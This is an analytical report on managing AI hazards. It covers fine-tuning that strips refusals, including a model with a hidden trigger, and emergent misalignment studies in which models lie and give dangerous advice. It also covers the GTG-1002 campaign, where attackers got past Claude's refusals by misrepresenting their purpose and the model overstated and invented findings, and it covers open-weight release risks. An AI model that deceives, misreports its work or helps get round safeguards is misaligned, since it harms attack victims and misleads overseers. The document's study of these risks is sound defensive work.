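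Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it respond to nearly any harmful request. With 100 examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 91.8%. The team then trained both models on popular public datasets with no harmful purpose: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which trains a model to work with images.

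| Model | Harmless training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened safeguards unevenly, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the categories most consistently affected. A developer that checked only the average refusal rate could therefore miss a larger loss in malware, the category closest to the intrusion entry.

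Both models are now old, and these percentages don't carry over to current ones. They also measure how readily a model answers, not how much harm the answers could do. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the same work, offers a practical lesson that has held up better. It describes a hypothetical company that customises a model for a school app without realising that it has also removed the safety measures, so nobody there would think to tell the owner of a hazard log.

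### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also give a model a tendency that the training didn't target. The best-known case is an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

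The experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither control produced the broad misbehaviour in the original tests, so the insecure code alone could not explain it. Betley's team suspected that the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). The lower figure is the fairer estimate because those questions were chosen before anyone saw the answers.

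Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to rule out general degradation from fine-tuning. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. Three other models showed it in one of two runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families it covers. The two open-weight ones also have more than 200 billion parameters, which is consistent with a link between the effect and model size.

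Other training data can produce higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts respectively. Training data with no malicious content can also lead to misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.88% and 4.52% after training on two sets of unusual but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological, compared with 4.01% in earlier work on misaligned code.

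These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. It also found that controlling for answer length largely removed the quick recovery others had reported. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. There is good evidence that the effect exists in some large models but much weaker evidence for any particular rate, so a developer shouldn't copy one into a hazard log as a probability of harm.

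### Repairs that pass the standard test

Schreiber and Goldstein think better training practice can avoid the problem. In their runs, the model learned the task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven cases with the effect, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task learning; in the other two, the model kept 75% and 87%. The results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) are less encouraging. Across the different learning schedules they tried, no strong run learned the training data as well and stayed better aligned. The two results can both be right, since early stopping sacrifices some task learning. Early stopping also works only if the person doing the fine-tuning knows to check for misalignment.

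Dubiński and colleagues tested three other repairs and found that each could hide the problem instead of removing it. The simplest repair dilutes the bad data with ordinary conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With instructions to format its answers like code, the rate was 22.3%.

Training on ordinary conversations afterwards worked better. After 10,000 conversations, the misalignment rate with the code-like format was only 0.41%, though still about ten times the rate on the standard test. The remaining method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected. This suppressed most misalignment on the standard questions, but instructions of a similar form could bring it back, even some with the opposite meaning. Training the model on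 its own answers reduced the problem in GPT-4.1 but did not eliminate it.

A tester could confirm the repair with a standard test, sign the entry in the hazard log and still be wrong about how the model behaves in settings that resemble its training data. Testing in those settings too could reveal the error, but a tester who receives a model that someone else fine-tuned may not know what those settings are.

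### Reopening entries and adding new ones

When fine-tuning removes refusals, a control has failed, so the team has to reopen the intrusion entry and either restore the control or find another. Fine-tuning that adds a specialist ability undermines an inability argument instead. For example, a security firm might train a model on its own reports of past break-ins. The model could become much better at intrusion and still refuse every request in the developer's refusal test. The test would not reveal the change, so the team would have to measure the ability again.

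Emergent misalignment is harder to handle because there may be no entry to reopen. A log for a coding assistant might include insecure code but not dangerous medical advice. An ordinary trigger is attached to an existing entry, so it can't flag a hazard that was never listed. The team would need a trigger for the whole log, so that any fine-tuning prompts a new search for unlisted hazards. That would be a lot of work if thousands of customers fine-tune the model, and a provider would probably have to automate most of the search.

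### On the provider's servers and on a user's machine

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, they upload data and the provider does the training. The provider can screen the data, mix in safety examples, test the finished model, filter its outputs and withdraw it. When someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer can do none of this. The developer can put conditions in the licence but has little means of enforcing them.

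In 2023, OpenAI's checks missed harmful fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues found that its general moderation tool flagged only 21% of the answers in their set of 100 harmful examples, and the screening on its fine-tuning service flagged none. GPT-4 could identify all 100, so better screening was possible. But none of the tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged a subtler set that also made the model comply with harmful requests. Mixing 100 safety examples into the harmful set reduced the fine-tuned model's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. Testing the finished model could also miss the problem. One model with a hidden trigger had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on the normal test and 63.3% when the trigger was present.

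Henderson and colleagues concluded that hosted and open models were on "a relatively even playing field" wherever providers offered fine-tuning. That was reasonable as a description of how easily refusals could be removed, but it is too strong for a hazard log, because only the provider of a hosted model can still withdraw a bad version and tighten the screening.

Providers also have to repair safeguards that nobody has fine-tuned away. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes how developers train models against known attacks while attackers keep finding new ones. According to developers' own figures, inputs designed to bypass safeguards have been succeeding less often. Attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. An entry that relies on these safeguards will therefore reopen now and then, but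 the provider can fix the fault on its own servers for all its users at once.

### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have tried to build refusals and other safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity but ordinary text does not. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model to avoid that behaviour despite the disturbance.

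Researchers commonly measure a defence's resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. O'Brien and colleagues report that outsiders can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps, and often fewer. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which aims to remove knowledge from a finished model. Even harmless training can undo a defence. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien's team trained the protected models on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

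### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They filtered out biology text that could be relevant to weapons, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, and over 90% of the data passed this check without further review. In one version, a small classifier model reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. A stricter version discarded every flagged document. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

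The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so the team removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

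The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what the earlier defences withstood. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not bring the knowledge back.

This is still not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone equipped to run 100 training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the team thinks an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data, though nobody has studied this relationship well.

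Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The researchers argue that the model adds little because a person with a search tool could find the same information directly. That is fair for these questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. The argument is less convincing for a task that requires combining many papers the person can't follow.

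Filtering also does little about tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but not for behaviour such as toxicity or willingness to comply. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Tice and colleagues that tried four sets of pretraining data. Emergent misalignment appeared after narrow fine-tuning in the models trained on all four, including the model that started out least misaligned.

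### Closing an entry on these defences

Filtering training data could support closing a narrow entry for a hosted model, such as *the model recalls specialist weapons-related biology without being given documents*. If a provider trained on filtered data and its own fine-tuning attacks failed to bring out the knowledge, that would be good evidence that the model lacks it. The provider would also have to bar customers from fine-tuning on such material or test the resulting models. A broader entry covering help with user-supplied documents would need other controls.

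The same evidence is weaker for an open-weight model. A developer can attack its own model before release, as OpenAI did with its open-weight models, but O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case and that other attacks would probably recover more. Their models were also small and not competitive with other open models of their size. A developer could record how much effort the defence withstood and accept the risk from attackers with fewer resources. But it would have to revisit that decision whenever computing or suitable data became cheaper, so the entry would not be closed.

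Intrusion is a poor candidate for filtering in either case, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to break into a network as it does to write and secure software. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of an ability too valuable to remove lightly. A developer that wants to sell a coding assistant will probably have to leave the ability in and rely on safeguards, which it can repair only while it hosts the model.

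## New uses and changed surroundings

A model can become more or less dangerous while its weights and safeguards stay the same. Suppose a provider fixes the refusals of its hosted model and closes the intrusion entry, and nobody fine-tunes the model afterwards. New kinds of people may start using the model, a customer may connect it to new tools, its total use may grow, and the networks that intruders target may become easier or harder to break into. Any of these changes can affect the number of intrusions, and the provider would not detect them by repeating its original tests.

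### From uses to events

The expected number of harmful events in a year is the number of uses that year multiplied by the average chance of harm per use. If that chance is one in a billion, a billion uses a year give one expected event, and 100 billion give 100.

The American aviation limit is also one in a billion, but per flight-hour. Every flight-hour needs an aircraft and a crew, so total flying can't grow a hundredfold in a few years, and limiting the risk per hour also limits the total risk. Use of an AI model can grow much faster, so someone who accepts a risk per use without specifying the number of uses hasn't specified how much total risk they are accepting.

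If uses of a model were independent, an average of one harmful event a year would mean a 63% chance of at least one in any given year (1 − e⁻¹). They are not independent, because a way around the model's safeguards that works for one person may work for everyone who hears of it, so harmful events may come in clusters.

The chance of harm per use can be split into three parts:

events per year = N × a × s × d

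Here N is the number of uses per year, *a* is the share of uses that are attempts at harm, *s* is the share of attempts in which the model gives help that works, and *d* is the share of those that outside defences fail to stop. If, for illustration, one use in a million is an attempted intrusion, the model gives working help in one attempt in a hundred, and defences fail to stop one in ten of those, the three shares multiply to one in a billion.

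| Change | Term | Before | After | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1 |
| A new group of attackers arrives | *a* | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 10 |
| A customer connects the model to better tools | *s* | 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 5 |
| Use grows | N | 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 |
| Outside defences improve | *d* | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

Each row changes one term and holds the others fixed, which is seldom realistic. If the extra 99 billion uses come from offices that summarise documents, *a* will fall as N rises, and the number of intrusions may hardly change. A skilled group of attackers may raise both *a* and *s*. The formula also counts events but not their severity, so it leaves out the extra damage a model could do once somebody connects it to a payment system.

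Tests of a model's abilities and refusals mainly concern *s*. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticize capability thresholds for often neglecting outside factors such as the threat landscape. They also find that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what models can do and pay less systematic attention to where and how people deploy them.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Safety engineers try to anticipate new uses by listing "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, the entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013) defines this as a use that the supplier did not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", a definition taken from a 1999 international guide. Standing on a chair to reach a shelf is an everyday example. The EU AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, adds misuse that results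 from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, so it covers new connections between systems as well as new users.

The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that this definition depends on an intended purpose without explaining whose intention counts. The Act partly answers this by defining the intended purpose as the use the provider intends. But the objection still has some force when one company develops a model and another builds it into a product, because the two may intend it for different uses.

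Deliberate harm fits awkwardly into the older idea of foreseeable misuse. According to the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, device standards class sabotage and intentional disregard of safety information as "abnormal use", a separate category. If AI developers drew the same line, their risk assessments could leave out most of the harms that people worry about. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by telling developers to identify foreseeable "uses, misuses, and abuses", with examples that include illegal content and help with cyber weapons.

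Developers can make such a list longer, but they can't show that it is complete. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, say that the key challenge of this step is to avoid overlooking a source of risk, and that certainty is never possible. They compiled a long catalogue as a checklist and warn readers not to treat it as exhaustive. If a second team searched independently and found nothing new, that would be some evidence that the list is good. But both teams will probably have learned from the same past incidents, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that incident databases favour events that attracted public attention.

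Older methods had the advantage of a narrow design to work from. In a hazard and operability study, for example, engineers ask what would happen if each part of a process had none, more or less of what the design calls for, which gives them a finite set of deviations to check. A general-purpose model has no comparably narrow design, and some of its future uses depend on products that don't exist yet.

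### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

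The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary security tools. The group got past the model's refusals by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, with five to twenty minutes of human attention.

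The model's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It overstated its findings, sometimes invented data, and reported obtaining login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Much of this was foreseeable. Anthropic had found an earlier case in June 2025, which it called "vibe hacking", in which people still directed the work closely. It had also measured cyber abilities doubling in six months and argued that models had become useful for both attack and defence. Anthropic had expected these abilities to develop further, but the speed at which they did so at scale stood out to it.

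A developer could therefore have written an entry about intrusion before the campaign, but its wording would have mattered. The example entry concerns a model that enables *an unskilled person* to carry out a multi-step intrusion. GTG-1002 was well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so the campaign would fall outside that entry, even though the model carried out most of it. A better entry would have covered attackers of any skill and recorded separately that the model may let new people attempt an intrusion and that it may let capable groups attempt many more at once.

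Counting uses would also have been awkward. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several every second. If the log had counted each request as a use, one campaign would have added thousands of uses to N and made the chance of harm per use look tiny. Counting campaigns or targets makes more sense for this hazard.

Anthropic spent ten days establishing the extent of the operation. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers, the automated filters that detect misuse, and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. In a hazard log, these would be new controls on a reopened entry.

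The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had access to the records but also sells the model and argues that defenders need it. Anthropic estimated the 80–90% figure from request volumes and patterns of activity. It names the product but not the model version, so its account doesn't separate what the attackers' framework contributed from what a newer model might have. Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. That may be true, but a campaign by a well-resourced group is weak evidence for it. Later activity does suggest that misuse is widespread. The index Malpedia lists 37 group labels under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, though the labels don't show how many of these groups were breaking into networks.

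### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. A version of it is built into Musk's social network, X, which gave its image abilities a much wider audience, according to the CMS law firm briefing *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Around the end of 2025, xAI introduced an image-editing feature on X. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that users could alter online images of real people with simple text instructions, and that many used the feature to make those people appear undressed.

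The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* (2026) describes two estimates of how many sexualised images the chatbot posted. The newspaper ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find images of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January.

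| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share of images that were sexualised | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The second figure is not a count of real victims, because CCDH didn't look at users' instructions and so couldn't separate edited photographs of real people from images that Grok made from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes. A third study, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), used a looser category and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of more than 20,000 images. All three measures, though different, indicate that making sexualized images was one of the main uses of the feature.

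Sexualised images of children were a small share of Grok's output but a large total. CCDH found 101 in its sample, or about one in 200 images. At that rate, Grok would have produced more than 23,000 in those 11 days.

Someone could probably have foreseen this. DeepLearning.AI's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that an app for undressing women in photographs appeared around 2019 and that governments have tried to limit such uses since. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok. Before release, a developer could have recorded the hazard as *users turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent, and publish them on the same platform*, rated its likelihood as high, and made a block on such edits a condition of launch. The New York Times reports that a few days of Grok's output surpassed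 collections of sexualised deepfakes from other websites, which counters the possible objection that undressing apps already existed.

X also had a legal duty in Britain to consider something close to this entry. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that since March 2025 the Online Safety Act has required services like X to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom is investigating whether X's assessment was good enough. In October 2026 it narrowed the case to the duties on illegal content, and it has not yet reached a finding.

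xAI and X added controls after the harm had occurred. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that on 9 January xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but left the ability in place. On 14 January, according to the German broadcaster DW, X announced that it had blocked all users from editing real people into revealing clothing. The Washington Times (2026) noted the next day that multiple reports suggested the block was not yet working. Still, X announced the block about two weeks after the images began to spread, so it probably didn't depend on any new research.

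Unlike the clearest examples of changed surroundings, this case involved a new feature, so an ordinary review of product changes should have caught the problem. The important change was the connection to a social network, where people could find photographs, alter them and publish the results in one place. The connection also divided responsibility between the platform and the model's developer, xAI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that in February Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. Ofcom could pursue the platform under that law but not the developer.

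### Old hazards in new settings

GTG-1002 relied mostly on existing open-source tools, and people had been making fake nude images for years. One could therefore argue that most "new" uses are old hazards in new settings, and that a developer needs only broad entries to cover them. Barrett and colleagues published their advice in January 2025, before both cases, and its categories of cyber weapons and illegal content already cover both.

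Broad entries are worth including in a hazard log because they make it less likely that a hazard has no entry, and the team can write them without predicting the next product. But a broad entry can stay correct while the assessment inside it becomes badly wrong. "Users may generate illegal content" was true of Grok before and after the editing feature was added, yet the number of images, the people harmed and the controls needed all changed within days.

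Broad entries are also harder to close. A team might close an entry about one tool on one platform because it can test the controls there, but it could hardly close "the model assists cyberattacks", which covers every attacker and every target. A sensible approach is to keep the broad entry open and list specific scenarios under it, each with its own assessment and status. The team can then add a scenario when somebody connects the model to a new platform, without having to decide whether the hazard is new.

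### Outside defences that lower risk

Changes outside the model can also reduce a risk. Once customers install a patch for a software flaw, an intrusion that relies on that flaw will fail, however capable the model is. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, so someone who gets a harmful design from a model may still be unable to obtain the DNA. Better detection can help a network's owner stop an intruder before any damage occurs.

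How much these defences help depends on how many routes to harm they block. A patch closes one flaw, but an intruder can look for another, so the risk of intrusion falls substantially only if organisations get faster at finding and patching flaws in general. DNA screening can block many harmful projects because they all need DNA from a supplier. But if some suppliers don't screen, a customer refused elsewhere can order from them. Victims of the sexualised images posted on X had almost no defence of their own, because much of the harm was done once an image was public.

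AI may improve some of these defences. Anthropic argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to GTG-1002 also make it useful for finding weaknesses, detecting threats and responding to attacks. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the campaign. This one example from the model's developer doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers.

A developer should still lower its estimate when good evidence shows that a defence works, since otherwise it may spend effort on a hazard that others have already reduced. The entry should name the defence and the organisation that runs it. For example, if the developer relies on DNA suppliers to screen their orders, it needs a way to learn that a large supplier has stopped screening, because its own tests of the model would not show this.

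## Release of model weights

A provider can repair or withdraw a model it hosts, but not the copies that other people download once it publishes the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

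The developer of an open-weight model also can't see what people do with their copies, so it may never learn that a hazard in its log has caused harm, and it can't cut off a user who misuses the model. A company that runs open-weight models for paying customers can ban a customer, but no provider oversees a person who runs the model on their own machine.

### Recalling a cabinet and recalling a file

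To recall a product, a manufacturer has to trace the units, reach the people who have them, and offer a remedy such as a repair or replacement. The manufacturer can do all three for the radar cabinet, and a developer can do the equivalent for a hosted model.

| What a recall needs | Radar cabinet | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable units | Serial numbers and a list of bases | The provider's own servers | An unknown number of copies, some altered or renamed |
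| An owner who can be reached | The commander of each base | The provider itself | Often anonymous, and may want the dangerous ability |
| A remedy | Refit the panel or stop using the cabinet | Patch or withdraw the model for everyone | A new version that people can ignore |

Researchers are working on the first condition. Casper and colleagues describe identifying marks built into a model's weights, and statistical tests that can show whether two models share an ancestor. These methods help identify a copy once somebody has found it, but they can't find one on a private computer.

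The second condition fails partly because of who bears the risk. The owner of a faulty car is usually among the people it could hurt, so they have a reason to respond to a recall notice. Someone who keeps a model to break into networks is not the victim of the break-in. They might even learn from a public notice that the model has an ability they didn't know about.

A partial remedy also achieves less for a model than for a physical product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but that motivated people can still get a copy elsewhere. Recalls of physical goods also miss some units, but a manufacturer that refits 90 of 100 sharp-edged cabinets leaves only ten hazards. When 90 of 100 people delete their copies of a model, the other ten can still share theirs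 with everyone.

Updates work better against accidents than against misuse. If an open-weight coding assistant writes insecure code, most businesses that use it will want the corrected version, though its developer can't guarantee that they install it. Someone who uses an open-weight model to break into computer systems has no reason to replace a version that already works for that purpose.

### After the developer loses control

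A recent finding about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows what reopening an entry can involve after release. The model turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. The finding comes from an October 2026 Epoch AI report, listed in the research organisation's *Open-weight models*.

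If Z.ai had closed an entry on this hazard, the finding would be a good reason to reopen it. The provider of a hosted model could try to block such requests for all its users, but Z.ai can't change the copies that other people hold. The useful responses have to come from browser makers, who can ship fixes sooner after publishing them, and from users, who can install updates promptly.

In the earlier formula for harmful events, *s* is the share of attempts in which the model gives help that works. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer reduce *s* by changing the model, because people can keep the most dangerous version they have and outsiders can improve it. The risk can still fall if outside defences improve or people move to a better model.

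Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their framework, which Z.ai developed with the social enterprise Concordia AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. If a model turns out after release to belong in the red zone, the framework leaves only "ecosystem-level responses". Developers can look for indirect signs of trouble, such as misuse of comparable hosted models or altered versions on public sites, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't restore developers' ability to see how people use the model. They recommend setting capability thresholds lower for open-weight models, to allow for what others may do with them.

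The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many measures outside the model. Organisations can protect themselves from cyberattacks with multi-factor authentication, networks divided into separate parts, and offline backups. Governments can prepare for biological attacks by stockpiling vaccines. The report finds little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against harms involving AI. They also do not fit well in a hazard log, because every control should have an owner, and the owners here would be thousands of organisations that have never seen the log and must pay for the controls themselves.

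The developer can still hold back a more capable model or publish one with stronger safeguards. Either choice limits how much risk the developer adds, but the earlier model remains available to anyone who prefers it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Since a developer can't correct a mistake after release, it has good reason to find out beforehand what others could do with the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to stop it refusing requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

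The team wanted to know whether the altered model would reach OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. They compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

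Fine-tuning gpt-oss reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general ability largely intact. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on three and one point above it on the fourth. On four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but on most of OpenAI's tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before fine-tuning.

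Cyber training on 264 practice exercises achieved little. The altered model stayed below o3 on the professional-level exercises, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought that many tries might be feasible for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to avoid detection on a live system.

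According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either domain. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This is more than most developers have done. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now lists worst-case misuse testing as a priority. But Casper and colleagues criticise the field for testing mainly fine-tuning, when other ways of altering a model can also weaken its safety, and this criticism applies to OpenAI's study. They also class OpenAI's filtering of training data as ineffective. Wallace and colleagues had found that gpt-oss was roughly as good at biology as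 o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model, although OpenAI had cut some of the biology data by about half for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini.

Wallace and colleagues tried to find the "ceiling" for misuse, but a test like theirs can only show the most capability that one team managed to elicit. They acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, their training data were limited, and further training on the filtered documents might have added more capability. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, which would make gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's tests provided a partial outside check.

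The cyber result seems more likely to go out of date than the biology result. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, which had little to do with security knowledge. A better scaffold might correct some of these faults, and anyone can write one. The biology result may last longer because the team gave its attacker a generous budget and found that taking the most common answer from many attempts didn't help. Neither result comes with an estimate of how long it will hold.

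Exceeding the bound may not matter much by the time somebody does it. On Epoch AI's general capabilities index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores about 152. Many attackers would now choose a newer model. OpenAI's entry would then matter less, but only because other developers had released more capable models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could have this "boiling frog" effect.

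### How far open-weight models trail

Developers of hosted models also need to follow open-weight releases. Researchers often measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that an open one matches, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, did this for GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI has measured the lag in general capability and, more recently, in cyber.

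| Measurement | Subject | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

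AISI found a narrower gap between open and closed models in cyber than in 2025, but the figures together don't show that open models are steadily catching up, because the general gap grew slightly and the latest cyber figure comes from a different index. The lag also depends on the task. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another model that was seven months older than it.

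AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large gains in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, did better but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

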